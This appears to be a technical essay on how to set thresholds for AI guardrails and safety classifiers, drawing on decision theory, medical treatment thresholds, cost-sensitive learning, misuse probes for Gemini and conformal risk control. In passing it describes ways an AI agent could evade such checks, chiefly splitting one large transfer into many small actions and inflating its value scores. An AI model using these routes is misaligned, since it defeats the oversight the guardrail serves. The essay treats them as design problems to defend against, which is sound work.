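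Gärdenfors and Sahlin do not define reliability precisely, but they suggest thinking of it as the likelihood that a function is the objectively correct one. That makes it similar to a posterior, and the reliability threshold similar to α. Dropping functions carries what they call epistemic risk, the risk of excluding the correct one. In the Bayesian guardrail, δ limits this risk. The chance of a bad outcome is a separate, pragmatic risk. Weirich points out that people can choose how much epistemic risk to take by moving the threshold, but under the worst-case rule they cannot choose how much pragmatic risk to take.

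With full information, the rule becomes expected utility maximisation, and with no information it ranks options by their worst possible outcomes. Gärdenfors and Sahlin let the threshold depend on a person's attitude to risk in the decision at hand, but Hill notes that they don't model this relationship formally, and he introduces a cautiousness coefficient to do so.

Weirich would rather keep expected utility. Following the statistician I. J. Good, he counts an option as rational if it maximises expected utility under at least one probability function in the person's set. To allow for unreliable probabilities, he treats the risk as part of the outcome, so every payoff from a poorly understood urn is worth somewhat less.

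This may work as an account of rational choice, but it is a poor guardrail. An agent could justify the large bet by pointing to the theory with ten red balls, unless the discount for risk was nearly $10 million. Someone would have to choose that discount, which seems no easier than choosing α.

### Should beliefs depend on what is at stake?

Standard decision theory keeps beliefs separate from preferences. The winds are the same whichever project the governor approves, so if he uses a probability of 10⁻⁵ one day and a higher one the next without new evidence, he seems to be letting his fears affect his beliefs. If an AI system's harm estimates rose whenever the stakes did, they would be hard to check against how often harm occurs.

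Hill replies that the governor's beliefs, which consist of his estimate and his confidence in it, are the same for both projects. The governor demands a different level of confidence for each. Hill's 2018 paper gives the example of Ann and Bob, who have the same confidence ranking and are considering a $1 billion bet that a ball from an unfamiliar urn will be black. Bob works with probabilities between 0.25 and 0.75, and Ann with the full range from 0 to 1. Ann also believes that the probability is between 0.25 and 0.75, but she isn't confident enough in that belief to stake $1 billion on it.

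A theorem in the 2013 paper supports this reading. If two people have the same utilities and the same confidence ranking, the first is more averse to ambiguity than the second exactly when the first uses a set at least as large at every level of stakes. Caution therefore appears only in the function from stakes to sets. Hill argues that the ordinary worst-case rule, which uses one fixed set, does not separate caution from knowledge, because a narrow set could reflect either better knowledge or a greater tolerance for uncertainty. A guardrail that reported only its plausible set would have the same problem, which it could avoid by reporting the posteriors and α separately.

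The separation also lets experts supply the ranking while policy makers decide how much confidence each decision needs. Climate scientists already report something like a ranking. In a 2025 talk, *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, Hill cites the UN climate panel's findings on climate sensitivity, a standard measure of how strongly the climate warms in response to carbon dioxide. The panel has high confidence that the figure is likely between 2.5 and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely below 5°C. A policy maker facing very high stakes might therefore decline to rely on the 5°C limit.

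This reply is convincing about belief, but it doesn't explain why the governor should refuse a bet with a good expected return. The philosopher John Broome, whom Hill quotes in the talk, advises people without firm probabilities to "stick with expected value theory" and do their best. Suppose the governor thinks the urn is equally likely to contain 10,000 red balls or ten. The average probability of red is then about 0.005, and the large bet has an expected gain of about $4.9 million, but if both theories count, the governor must still refuse it under Hill's rule.

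Hill would question where the 50% came from. His model is for cases where the evidence doesn't justify such a precise figure. A Bayesian guardrail assigns precise posteriors, so its designers would need another reason for caution, such as doubts about the priors or the network that approximates the posteriors.

Hill also shows that people who follow his rule need not accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, the usual test of incoherent betting. But they can end up with a gamble they would have refused as a single bet. A thousand small bets on the same draw add up to the large bet, and if the governor judges each one separately, he accepts them all. An AI agent could get past a stakes-dependent guardrail in the same way, by splitting one large transfer of money into many small ones. To prevent this, the guardrail would have to calculate the combined stakes of all actions that depend on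 the same uncertain fact.

### What fixes the required confidence

Hill's axioms require only that higher stakes never call for less confidence. Many functions meet this condition, and they can lead to opposite verdicts on the same action. Hill treats the choice among them as a value judgement, which policy makers can state or an observer can infer from their decisions.

The confidence ranking doesn't supply a number either, because it orders sets of theories without measuring how much more confidence one set deserves than the next. Hill sees this as a practical advantage, because experts find it easier to say which of two judgements they are more confident in than to quantify the difference. It is a drawback for a risk budget, because a designer who knows only that one set ranks above another can't calculate how often the true theory will be outside a given set.

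The stakes also need a definition. Besides the worst outcome, Hill lists as possible measures the best outcome, the gap between the two, the probability of falling below some limit, and the worst outcome among all the available options. For an AI agent, the worst outcome is probably a bad measure. Almost any action could conceivably end in disaster, so nearly all actions would have the highest stakes and the guardrail would almost always use its largest set. The probability of falling below a limit avoids this problem, but the designer must first decide which theories to use to calculate it.

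The theorem about the Bayesian guardrail's plausible set suggests a way to derive the function from a risk budget, which goes beyond anything in Hill's model. Let S be the most harm that could follow if the true theory dropped out of the set. The theorem limits the chance of that to δ, so the expected harm from this failure is at most δ × S. If r is the expected harm that the designers will accept from it, they can set δ = r ÷ S, and the condition on α becomes

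α < r × prior of the true theory ÷ S.

With r = 0.01 and a prior of 1/1,024, α must be below about 0.00001 when S = 1, and below about 0.00000001 when S = 1,000. The limit on α is inversely proportional to the stakes, which gives Hill's maxim a numerical form. But this covers only part of the risk budget, since an allowed action can still turn out badly even when the true theory counts. Setting α this low would also be restrictive, since the slot-machine guardrail already blocks a lot with α just under 0.00005.

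### A fixed cut-off tested on coin bets

If no theory ever drops out, a worst-case guardrail may learn nothing. For example, a set of theories might include every possible coin, from one that never lands heads to one that always does. Even after 100 heads in a row, Bayesian updating of each theory leaves the probability of heads anywhere between 0 and 1, because evidence doesn't change what the theories at the two ends predict.

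Alpha Cut, a recent rule for updating sets of theories, is meant to solve this problem. It drops any probability distribution that assigned the evidence less than α times the probability assigned by the best distribution. If α is 0.75 and the best distribution assigned the evidence a probability of 0.8, the rule drops any that assigned it less than 0.6. The cut-off α applies to relative likelihoods, so unlike the guardrail's plausibility threshold, it doesn't take priors into account.

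*Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) tested the rule with simulated coins. Each coin had a fixed probability of heads (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9), unknown to the players. Each test had 1,000 games. In each game, a player saw four new tosses, remembered all earlier ones, and then bet on heads, bet on tails or abstained. A heads ticket had a random price between 0 and 1 and paid 1 if the coin landed heads, and a tails ticket cost 1 minus that price.

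An ordinary Bayesian player, "Stan", started as if he had already seen one head and one tail, and chose the bet with the higher expected payoff. The Alpha Cut player started with a wide set of distributions, ranging from one that corresponded to having seen 99 heads and one tail to one that corresponded to the reverse. This player valued each bet at three-quarters of its best expected payoff plus one-quarter of its worst. Peden and colleagues used this optimistic rule because it had consistently done best among rules for sets of probabilities in earlier coin-betting studies. A third player used the same set and rule but no cut-off.

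The Alpha Cut player did about as well as Stan with moderately biased coins and worse with the extreme ones. It did not do significantly better than the player without the cut-off. Peden and colleagues also tried a variant that favored whichever side had come up more often. This variant matched Stan on the extreme coins but did poorly on the others.

These profits are weak evidence about guardrails. The bettors gave most weight to the best case, whereas a guardrail of the kind Hill's rule suggests would be based only on the worst case. The bettors could never lose more than 1 on a bet, while a guardrail must handle rare harms that far outweigh the benefit of a typical action. The stakes had the same range in every game, so the experiment did not test Hill's idea of varying the set with the stakes.

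The calculations behind individual bets are more informative. Suppose eight of the first nine tosses were heads and a heads ticket costs 0.70.

| Player | Probability of heads | Probability of tails | Value of heads bet | Value of tails bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stan | 0.818 | 0.182 | +0.118 | −0.118 |
| Optimist without a cut-off | 0.083 to 0.982 | 0.018 to 0.917 | +0.057 | +0.393 |
| Optimist with Alpha Cut | 0.736 to 0.982 | 0.688 to 0.917 | +0.220 | +0.560 |

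Both optimists bet on tails, although the coin has landed heads eight times out of nine. The Alpha Cut player's intervals also contradict each other, since heads and tails can't both have a probability above 0.68. This happens because Peden and colleagues apply the cut-off separately to each outcome the player considers, which raises that outcome's lower limit to 0.75 times its upper limit.

A bettor who judges each bet by its worst case would also make the mistake of choosing tails, because the lower limits of the Alpha Cut intervals are +0.036 for heads and +0.388 for tails. Without the cut-off, both bets could have an expected loss, so this bettor would abstain.

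The contradiction can guarantee a loss. After three heads and one tail, the lower limits are 0.736 for heads and 0.721 for tails. If each ticket costs 0.60, the Alpha Cut player buys both, paying 1.20 for a certain return of 1. Peden and colleagues note that the optimistic rule is not essential to this result.

The decisions of a guardrail that worked this way would depend on how its designers phrased the question. If heads stands for a harmless outcome and tails for a harmful one, then after the same four tosses, a guardrail that starts from the probability of "harmless" gets a worst-case harm of 1 − 0.736 = 0.264. One that starts from the probability of "harmful" gets 0.962. With C = 0.5, the first allows the action and the second blocks it. The Bayesian guardrail avoids this inconsistency because it selects the plausible theories once and uses the same set for every question.

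Peden and colleagues also describe a player who starts with every possible coin in the set and then sees only heads. The player's interval for heads is 0.75 to 1 after the first toss and is unchanged after 200, when Stan's estimate is about 0.995. The interval gets stuck only when every toss has the same result, but a guardrail's record looks like this if all the actions so far have been harmless. With a worst-case harm of 0.25 and C = 0.05, the guardrail would still block actions after 200 harmless ones.

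This result, like the contradictory intervals, depends on applying the cut-off to the probability of a single toss. If the cut-off applied to the probability of the whole record of 200 heads, a coin with a heads probability of p would stay only if p²⁰⁰ were at least 0.75, so p would have to be at least 0.9986. The worst-case harm would then be about 0.0014. A posterior also reflects the whole record, so if two coins start with equal priors, 200 heads make the one with p = 0.75 about 10²⁵ times less probable than one that always lands heads.

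Using the whole record doesn't help when the record is very short. After one toss that lands heads, Alpha Cut with α = 0.75 drops the fair coin and also a distribution that gave heads a probability of 0.70. In a guardrail, the same cut-off would eliminate a theory that predicts harm 30% of the time after one harmless action. Peden and colleagues chose 0.75 as a compromise between learning quickly and representing ignorance, and did not consider a harm budget. In their coin game, a cut-off of 0.505 or lower would keep the fair coin after one toss. The cut-off has to be lower when there are more possible outcomes. For example, a cut-off of 0.5 would drop a fair die after one roll.

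Hill's updating rule in *Updating confidence in beliefs* (2022) uses a different cut-off at each level of confidence. In one example, a theory must have given the evidence a probability of at least 0.05 at the low level, 0.01 at the medium level and 0.001 at the high level. A theory that gave the evidence a probability of 0.005 would fail the first two tests and pass the third. It would therefore have no influence on routine decisions, but it would still count when the stakes called for the high-confidence set, provided it was in that set to begin with.

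## A treatment threshold from the costs of two errors

Under Hill's rule, the stakes affect which theories count, but the rule does not change the harm threshold C. So far the values of C, such as 0.05 for the folder and 0.1 for the slot machine, have been chosen for illustration. Medicine has a method for deriving such a number. Doctors often have to choose between treating and waiting before they know whether a patient is ill. In the 1970s, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how probable the illness must be for treatment to be the better choice.

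Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. Let B be how much better off an ill patient is with treatment than without it, and let H be how much worse off a healthy patient is. If p is the probability of illness, treatment gains p × B on average and loses (1 − p) × H. The two are equal at

p = H ÷ (H + B),

and above that probability the doctor should treat. If treatment helps the ill nine times as much as it hurts the healthy, the threshold is 10%.

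For a guardrail, blocking takes the place of treating. Suppose that blocking a harmless action loses b, that allowing a harmful one loses L, and that the other two outcomes cost nothing. Blocking then has an expected loss of (1 − p) × b and allowing has an expected loss of p × L, so the guardrail should block when

p > b ÷ (b + L).

The right-hand side is C, which is 0.001 when b = 1 and L = 999. Even an arbitrary C implies how much worse one error is than the other. At C = 0.05, a harmful deletion is 19 times as bad as a needless block, and at C = 0.1, an explosion of the slot machine is only nine times as bad as a missed pull.

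The derivation uses a single probability, so it fits the posterior average better than the worst case. A designer who compares a worst-case estimate with this C adds caution twice, through L and through α.

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of testing first, which gives two thresholds between which a test is worthwhile. For a suspected clot in the lung, their method puts the lower threshold at 1.8%. Below that, according to *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism*, doctors should not order the initial blood test, because a positive result would require a CT scan that does more harm than good.

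For a guardrail, the equivalent of a test is asking a human. Let a be the loss from a review, and suppose the reviewer is always right. Asking is then the best option when p is between a ÷ L and 1 − a ÷ b. With b = 1, L = 999 and a = 0.1, the guardrail should ask when p is between about 0.0001 and 0.9, and block without asking only when the probability of harm is above 0.9. The range is narrower if reviewers make mistakes.

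### Clots against bleeding

People who have had a blood clot in a vein usually take anticoagulants for three to six months. Continuing after that prevents some new clots but causes bleeding. Djulbegovic and colleagues calculated a threshold from a trial of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban. Over 6 to 12 months, 42 of 594 patients on placebo (7.1%) had another clot, compared with 8 of 602 on the drug (1.3%), a relative reduction of 81.2%. The drug also raised the risk of bleeding by 4.8 percentage points.

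If a clot and a bleed are equally bad, the drug is worth taking when 0.812 × the risk of another clot exceeds 0.048, or when that risk is above 5.9%. The average patient in the placebo group was just above this threshold. Most patients consider a bleed about three-quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers it to 0.3%. The same trial data therefore support thresholds that differ by a factor of about 20, solely because patients weigh clots and bleeds differently.

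Djulbegovic and colleagues also show how easy it is to misapply the formula. If p is the probability that the patient has the disease, and the benefit of treatment includes the 7.1% recurrence rate, the threshold comes out at 83%, which no guideline recommends. This counts recurrence twice, since another clot is both the disease and the outcome.

A guardrail designer could make a similar mistake. If p is the probability that a request violates a policy, L has to be the average harm per violation, including violations that cause no harm. If p is the probability that harm occurs, L is the size of that harm. When one violation in 14 causes harm, using the averaged L with the probability of harm understates the harm by a factor of 14.

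### When correct decisions also have costs

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a general form for classifiers, in which all four outcomes can have a cost. In guardrail terms, let c₁₀ be the cost of blocking a harmless action, c₀₀ of allowing a harmless one, c₀₁ of allowing a harmful one and c₁₁ of blocking a harmful one. Then

C = (c₁₀ − c₀₀) ÷ (c₁₀ − c₀₀ + c₀₁ − c₁₁).

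*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives a medical example with costs of 5 for an unneeded intervention, 95 for an undetected disease, 15 for a detected one and 0 for leaving a healthy person alone. The threshold is 5 ÷ (5 + 95 − 15), or about 5.9%. Ignoring the cost of a detected disease would give 5%. Blocking a harmful action can also have a cost, for instance if someone has to investigate it.

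The costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, a bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% of the amount if it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above 15.5%, and a $10,000 payment if it is above 2.1%.

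This threshold never falls below 1.96%, however large the payment, because the bank's earnings grow along with its possible loss. In Hill's two bets, the gains and losses grow by the same factor, so C does not change. A larger L lowers C only when L grows by a larger factor than the value of the action.

### Why the probabilities must be accurate

The cost formula requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that among actions with an estimated harm probability of 1%, about 1% turn out to be harmful. Calibrating the estimates in this sense is separate from choosing the thresholds.

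A treatment threshold requires accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine dividing every prediction of a cancer model by ten. The model would still rank patients equally well, but a man with a 40% risk would be told it was 4% and decline a biopsy. Similarly, if a guardrail underestimated the probability of harm tenfold, a threshold of C = 0.001 would let through actions with a true harm probability of up to 0.01, as if L were 99 instead of 999.

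Training data can cause errors of this size when harmful examples are far more common in it than in use. Elkan proves a formula that corrects for the difference. Suppose half the training examples are harmful but only one in 1,000 real actions is. A score of 0.99 then corresponds to a harm probability of about 0.09, and a score of 0.5 to exactly 0.001. In use, a cut-off of 0.5 on the score would therefore imply that L is 999 times b, rather than equal concern for both errors. The correction assumes that harmful actions look the same in training and in use, but attackers can make this false by changing their methods.

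*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) describes 0.5 as the usual cut-off for safety classifiers, but found that two fine-tuned ones, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, had the highest F1 at around 0.1. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that are flagged. It doesn't include L or b, so 0.1 doesn't follow from any stated costs either.

The right formula can still give a useless guardrail if the scores carry little information. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) applied a fixed break-even threshold to language models that sorted support tickets. In seven set-ups, the rule deferred every ticket because the models' confidence scores were too weak to justify any automatic decision. But for four trained classifiers, thresholds selected on calibration data reduced the modelled cost.

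### Comparing guardrails when people dispute the costs

People who agree on the probabilities may still disagree about L. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) applies Elkan's rule to a filter that keeps poisoned documents away from an AI system, and treats the cost ratio as "a governance input". Its example ratios of 1, 5, 10 and 20 give thresholds of 0.5, 0.17, 0.09 and 0.05.

Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and a colleague introduced in 2006, compares tests over a whole range of thresholds. Each threshold implies an exchange rate between the two errors. At 10% the odds are 1 to 9, so a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The net benefit of a test is

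(share of patients who are ill and test positive) − w × (share who are healthy and test positive),

where w is the odds at the threshold, in this case 1/9.

In an example from Vickers and colleagues, 10% of men with a raised level of a prostate marker have high-grade cancer. A further test detects 40% of these cancers and correctly clears 90% of the other men. The net benefits work out as follows, with a biopsy for nobody scoring zero:

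| Threshold | Missed cancer relative to needless biopsy | Net benefit of the test | Net benefit of biopsy for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 times as bad | 0.035 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 9 times as bad | 0.030 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 times as bad | 0.018 | −0.125 |

The test is better than biopsying everyone at any threshold above about 7%. Doctors whose preferred thresholds range from 10% to 20% can therefore all choose it over the other two policies without agreeing on a single threshold. Vickers and colleagues warn against using the curve to choose the threshold. People first have to decide which thresholds are reasonable, given the harms of the two errors.

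The same calculation can compare two versions of Claude Code's auto mode: the fast filter alone, and the filter with its second stage. With Anthropic's error rates, if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the filter alone has the higher net benefit only if a missed dangerous action is more than about 780 times as bad as a needless block. If one in 100 is dangerous, the figure is about 77. A team could choose between the versions by agreeing on whether L is above or below that figure, without settling its exact value.

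### How a budget sets a price of harm

Those responsible may prefer to declare a risk budget r instead of a cost ratio. The two are connected, because maximising usefulness within a budget determines how much usefulness to give up to avoid a given amount of harm.

Suppose three proposed actions have harm probabilities of 0.001, 0.004 and 0.008, and values of 1, 1 and 10. The budget for expected harm is 0.009. A uniform threshold that admits the third action also admits the first two, and all three together would use 0.013. The highest total value it can achieve within the budget is therefore 2.

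Ranking by value per unit of risk does much better. The ratios are 1,000, 250 and 1,250, so we choose the third action and then the first. Together they use exactly 0.009 of risk and have a value of 11.

A penalty on expected harm gives the same selection. Suppose the penalty is 500 per unit of expected harm, and an action is allowed if its value exceeds its penalty. The penalties are 0.5, 2 and 4, so the first and third actions pass. No other selection within the budget can have a higher total value. This selection has the highest possible total value after subtracting penalties. A selection with no more harm has no larger a total penalty, so if its total value were higher, it would also be higher after subtracting penalties, which is impossible.

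Changing the budget changes the price:

| Budget | Allowed actions | Total value | Price per unit of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.013 | All three | 12 | Below 250 |
| 0.009 | First and third | 11 | Between 250 and 1,000 |
| 0.008 | Third only | 10 | Between 1,000 and 1,250 |

The price replaces L in the earlier cost rule. If an action has value b only when it turns out harmless, the guardrail should allow it when (1 − p) × b exceeds p × price. At a price of 500, C is about 0.002 for an action worth 1 and about 0.02 for an action worth 10. A single C for all actions makes sense only if they are about equally valuable.

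Ranking actions by their ratio of value to risk can fail when single actions use up much of the budget. Suppose the budget is 0.009, one action has a risk of 0.001 and a value of 2, and another has a risk of 0.009 and a value of 10. The first has the better ratio, but allowing it leaves too little budget for the second, which is the better choice. This matters little when there are many small actions, because the loss is never more than the value of the first action that doesn't fit.

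A more serious difficulty is that a guardrail evaluates actions one at a time, so designers would have to estimate from past traffic how much value to require per unit of risk, and raise that requirement if the budget ran down too fast. They would also have to score the value of each action, and an agent that could inflate those scores could take more risk.

### The weights behind Gemini's misuse probes

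Published AI classifiers use both approaches, though the cap is usually on false alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) formulates the choice of threshold both ways, as catching as many attacks as possible within a false-alarm budget and as maximising declared benefits minus declared costs. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) reports that its classifier caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses with at most 5% of safe items flagged. Such a cap limits overcaution but not missed harm.

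In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes, small classifiers that use the internal activations of Google's Gemini model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts and 5 for missed attacks. When they compared the probes on test data, they also included false alarms on harmless security questions, with a weight of 2.

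The weights apply to error rates, not individual errors, so a tenfold weight on the false-alarm rate doesn't make one false alarm count ten times as much as one missed attack. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is an attack. In a million prompts, a 1% false-alarm rate then means 9,990 false alarms, while a 1% miss rate means ten missed attacks. The tenfold weight therefore makes each missed attack about 100 times as bad as each false alarm, which corresponds to C ≈ 0.01. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the ratio is about 1,000.

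Kramár and colleagues had first given missed attacks a weight of 1. They changed it to 5 because the miss rates were extremely high. For the probe design they selected, the test results were:

| Error | Weight of 1 on missed attacks | Weight of 5 on missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 2.01% | 6.71% |
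| Missed short attacks | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 39.38% | 26.25% |
| Missed attacks that another model had hidden in a story | 69.61% | 42.46% |

If one prompt in 1,000 is a short attack and the rest are ordinary prompts, the change adds about 4,900 false alarms per million prompts and catches 81 more attacks. The change is worthwhile if a missed attack is more than about 60 times as bad as a false alarm. The weights were a judgement about tolerable error rates and were revised after the results were known. They were not an estimate of the damage from an attack.

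Kramár and colleagues also tried something like Pauker and Kassirer's range for testing. They used the probe's result for clear cases and sent the rest, about 8% of prompts, to a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide.

### When the possible loss is catastrophic

As L grows, b ÷ (b + L) approaches zero. If b = 1 and L is a billion, C is about one in a billion. The argument of Ord and colleagues implies that the chance of a flaw in the guardrail's own reasoning could easily exceed C, so the guardrail would have to block everything.

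*Removable Defects* (2026) accepts that a detector must move "toward paranoia" as the stakes rise, but argues that better detection can limit the burden. To survive fatal events of severity L, a system needs a miss rate proportional to 1/L, while the resources required for detection grow only with the logarithm of L. For example, if each independent check misses one dangerous action in ten, six checks together miss one in a million. Real checks often share blind spots, however, so their misses are not independent. The paper also concedes that labelled catastrophes are scarce, because a well-run system stops producing them. Detectors therefore have to learn from history, simulations or other systems' failures.

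Designers could instead put an upper bound on L. If no outcome counts as worse than 999,999 needless blocks, C never falls below one in a million. But the bound then determines C for every disaster that reaches it, so the guardrail would apply the same threshold to an action that might destroy a city and one that might destroy a country. Choosing the bound is also as hard as choosing L.

Ignoring very small probabilities also prevents total blocking. Unlike the α test, which removes implausible theories, this approach ignores unlikely outcomes even under the most plausible theory. But small risks add up. Suppose the guardrail ignores any risk below one in a million, and an agent takes a million actions, each with an independent one-in-two-million chance of disaster. The guardrail ignores the risk every time, but the chance of at least one disaster is about 39%. Adding up the risks over the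 whole run avoids this problem, but the designers then need a risk budget for the run.

A hard cap on the probability of disaster needs no value for L, and designers can take it from limits that society already accepts for other hazards. It still implies a tradeoff between harm and benefit, which can be absurd if the cap rules out an enormously valuable action for exceeding it slightly. The cap also ignores differences in risk below it, so the guardrail would allow a risky action even if a slightly less useful one were much safer. Adding an ordinary penalty for harm below the cap would fix that. The cap may be impossible to meet when blocking is dangerous too, as it might be for an agent defending a hospital's network against an attack. In such cases b is also large, and the cost formula works better than a cap.

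A cap of zero is the extreme case. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) reports a "pessimistic" threshold for guardrail classifiers, equal to the lowest score of any known harmful example. This threshold misses no harmful examples in the data used to set it. But a single mislabelled example could lower it and cause many needless blocks, and a new harmful request may still score lower than every known one.

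## Conformal risk control on medical scans

A guardrail threshold set at the lowest score of any known harmful example misses a new harmful request only if the new one scores lower still. If developers have n examples, and each of the n + 1 harmful requests, including the new one, is equally likely to be the new one, the chance of a miss is at most 1/(n + 1). With 99 examples, that is at most 1%.

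Conformal risk control extends this argument to budgets that allow some missed harm. It calculates the harm threshold C directly from a risk budget r and a set of labelled cases. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024; first posted online in 2022) describes the method, which needs no theories, priors or plausibility threshold α, and no judgement of how bad a missed harm is relative to a needless block. It does need labelled cases that are representative of future ones.

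### Missed tumour pixels

One of the original experiments looked for polyps, which are growths in the gut, in colonoscopy images. A neural network called PraNet scores each pixel for how likely it is to belong to a polyp, and the system marks every pixel that scores above C. The loss for an image is the share of the polyp's pixels that the system misses. Lowering C reduces this loss but marks more healthy tissue, much as a stricter guardrail blocks more harmless actions.

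Luo and Zhou (2025), in *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation*, repeated the experiment with PraNet and five public image collections. The network had been trained on 1,000 images, which left 798. In each of 100 trials, they randomly assigned 70% of these to calibration and tested the resulting threshold on the rest. On average, the system missed 4.7% of a polyp's pixels with r = 0.05, 10.0% with r = 0.10, and 19.9% with r = 0.20. The average was therefore at or just below the budget in each case.

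The guarantee holds however bad the network is, but a bad network needs a very low C and so marks a lot of healthy tissue. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) fine-tuned PraNet with the risk limit built into training, which cut the rate of wrongly marked pixels by 23–42% on average across the budgets tested.

### From the budget to the threshold

The method has three requirements. Each loss must be between 0 and 1, it must never rise as the threshold becomes more cautious, and the most cautious setting must keep every loss at or below r. Marking every pixel, for example, misses nothing. The developer then lists candidate thresholds, adds up the losses of the n calibration cases at each one, and picks the least cautious threshold for which

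(sum of the n losses + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ r.

The added 1 stands for the next case, whose loss is unknown but can't be more than 1. If no threshold passes, the developer uses the most cautious setting.

With n = 199 and r = 0.05, the sum plus 1 can be at most 200 × 0.05 = 10, so the calibration losses may add up to 9. Suppose four candidate thresholds give these sums:

| C | Sum of the 199 losses | (Sum + 1) ÷ 200 | Within the budget? |
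|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21.0 | 0.110 | No |
| 0.3 | 12.4 | 0.067 | No |
| 0.2 | 8.6 | 0.048 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.025 | Yes |

The developer would choose C = 0.2. Unlike the cost formula, this method doesn't need the scores to be accurate probabilities. If the network divided all its scores by ten, the method would choose a C ten times lower and mark the same pixels.

Suppose a guardrail's loss is 1 for each harmful action it releases and 0 otherwise. The meaning of the risk budget r then depends on the calibration set. If the set contains only harmful actions, r limits the share of harmful actions that the guardrail releases. If the set contains all kinds of proposed actions, r limits harmful releases as a share of all proposals. In that second case, if only one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, a guardrail that releases everything still meets a budget of r = 0.05.

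### Why the average stays within the budget

The proof compares the chosen threshold with an ideal one that a developer could calculate only by seeing the next case's label in advance.

1. Put the n calibration cases and the next case together. The ideal threshold is the least cautious candidate at which all n + 1 losses add up to at most (n + 1) × r. It does not depend on the order of the cases.
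2. At the chosen threshold, the n calibration losses plus 1 add up to at most (n + 1) × r. The next case's true loss is at most 1, so all n + 1 true losses also stay within that total. The chosen threshold therefore passes the test for the ideal one and must be at least as cautious. This is also true if the developer had to fall back on the most cautious setting.
3. More caution never raises a loss. The next case's loss at the chosen threshold is therefore no higher than at the ideal one.
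4. At the ideal threshold, the n + 1 losses average at most r. Exchangeability means that each of the n + 1 cases is equally likely to be the next one, so the next case's expected loss at the ideal threshold is at most r. By step 3, its expected loss at the chosen threshold is also at most r.

The proof makes no assumption about the network or about how images vary, and it holds for any number of calibration cases.

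The method is also not much more cautious than necessary. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) restates the theorem that the expected loss is at least r − 2/(n + 1) if the cases are independent and the losses meet a continuity condition. With n = 199 and r = 0.05, the expected loss is then between 0.04 and 0.05.

Andéol and colleagues extend the method to systems with several thresholds. In object detection, one threshold determines which detections to keep, and later ones determine how much to enlarge each object's box and how many labels to give it. Their procedure sets these thresholds in sequence from a single calibration set. Designers of a guardrail with a fast filter and a slower second stage would face a similar problem.

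### What the average can hide

Because the budget r only limits the average loss, an unlucky calibration set can leave the true loss above r. If a developer calibrates a threshold on 199 independent harmful examples with no tied scores and allows nine misses, the true miss rate averages 5% over many calibration sets. But the true miss rate is above 5% for about 46% of the sets and above 7% for about 10%. A developer can't tell from the calibration set whether its true miss rate is too high, so some prefer guarantees that hold with probability 1 − δ.

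In *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*, Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026) saw this with a network that outlines organs in CT scans. They randomly split the scans into calibration and test sets 20 times. For the stomach, the measured loss was within the budget in only 55% of the splits. The theorem concerns the average over splits, so this result doesn't contradict it.

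The average also combines easy and hard cases. In Luo and Zhou's experiment with r = 0.10, the share of the polyp that the system found had a standard deviation of 0.251. The largest possible standard deviation with an average of 0.90 is 0.30, which would occur if the system missed 10% of the polyps completely and found every pixel of the others. The actual result is fairly close to this extreme, so most of the missed pixels were in a minority of images, and the 10% average understates how much the system missed for those patients.

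Luo and Zhou reduced the spread by recalibrating the network's scores, adapting the threshold to each image, and calibrating separately for groups of images with similar predicted polyp sizes. The standard deviation fell to 0.158, and the average loss was 9.2%. Separate calibration extends the guarantee to each group, but the developer must define the groups in advance. No method can guarantee the same for every possible kind of image without assumptions about how the data are distributed.

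How the losses are averaged within a case matters too. Hulsman, Comte and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, give the example of a system that finds nine of ten lung nodules in one scan and one of two in another. This is 83% of all nodules, but an average of 70% per scan. They used the average per scan because a system can find most nodules overall while doing badly for patients who have few.

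All these figures also depend on the labels being right, and radiologists often disagree about what counts as a nodule. Hulsman and colleagues' system found 91.35% of the nodules that at least three radiologists had marked, with 2.25 false alarms per scan, but it could not efficiently detect those that only one had marked. A guardrail's risk budget would likewise apply to whatever its labellers called harmful, and any harm they failed to recognise would count as a loss of 0.

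### The smallest budget that labelled cases can support

Even if every calibration loss is 0, the left-hand side of the test is 1/(n + 1). If r is smaller than that, no threshold passes and the method uses the most cautious setting.

| Budget r | Cases needed with no losses | Cases needed if one has a loss of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 39 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 199 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 1,999 |
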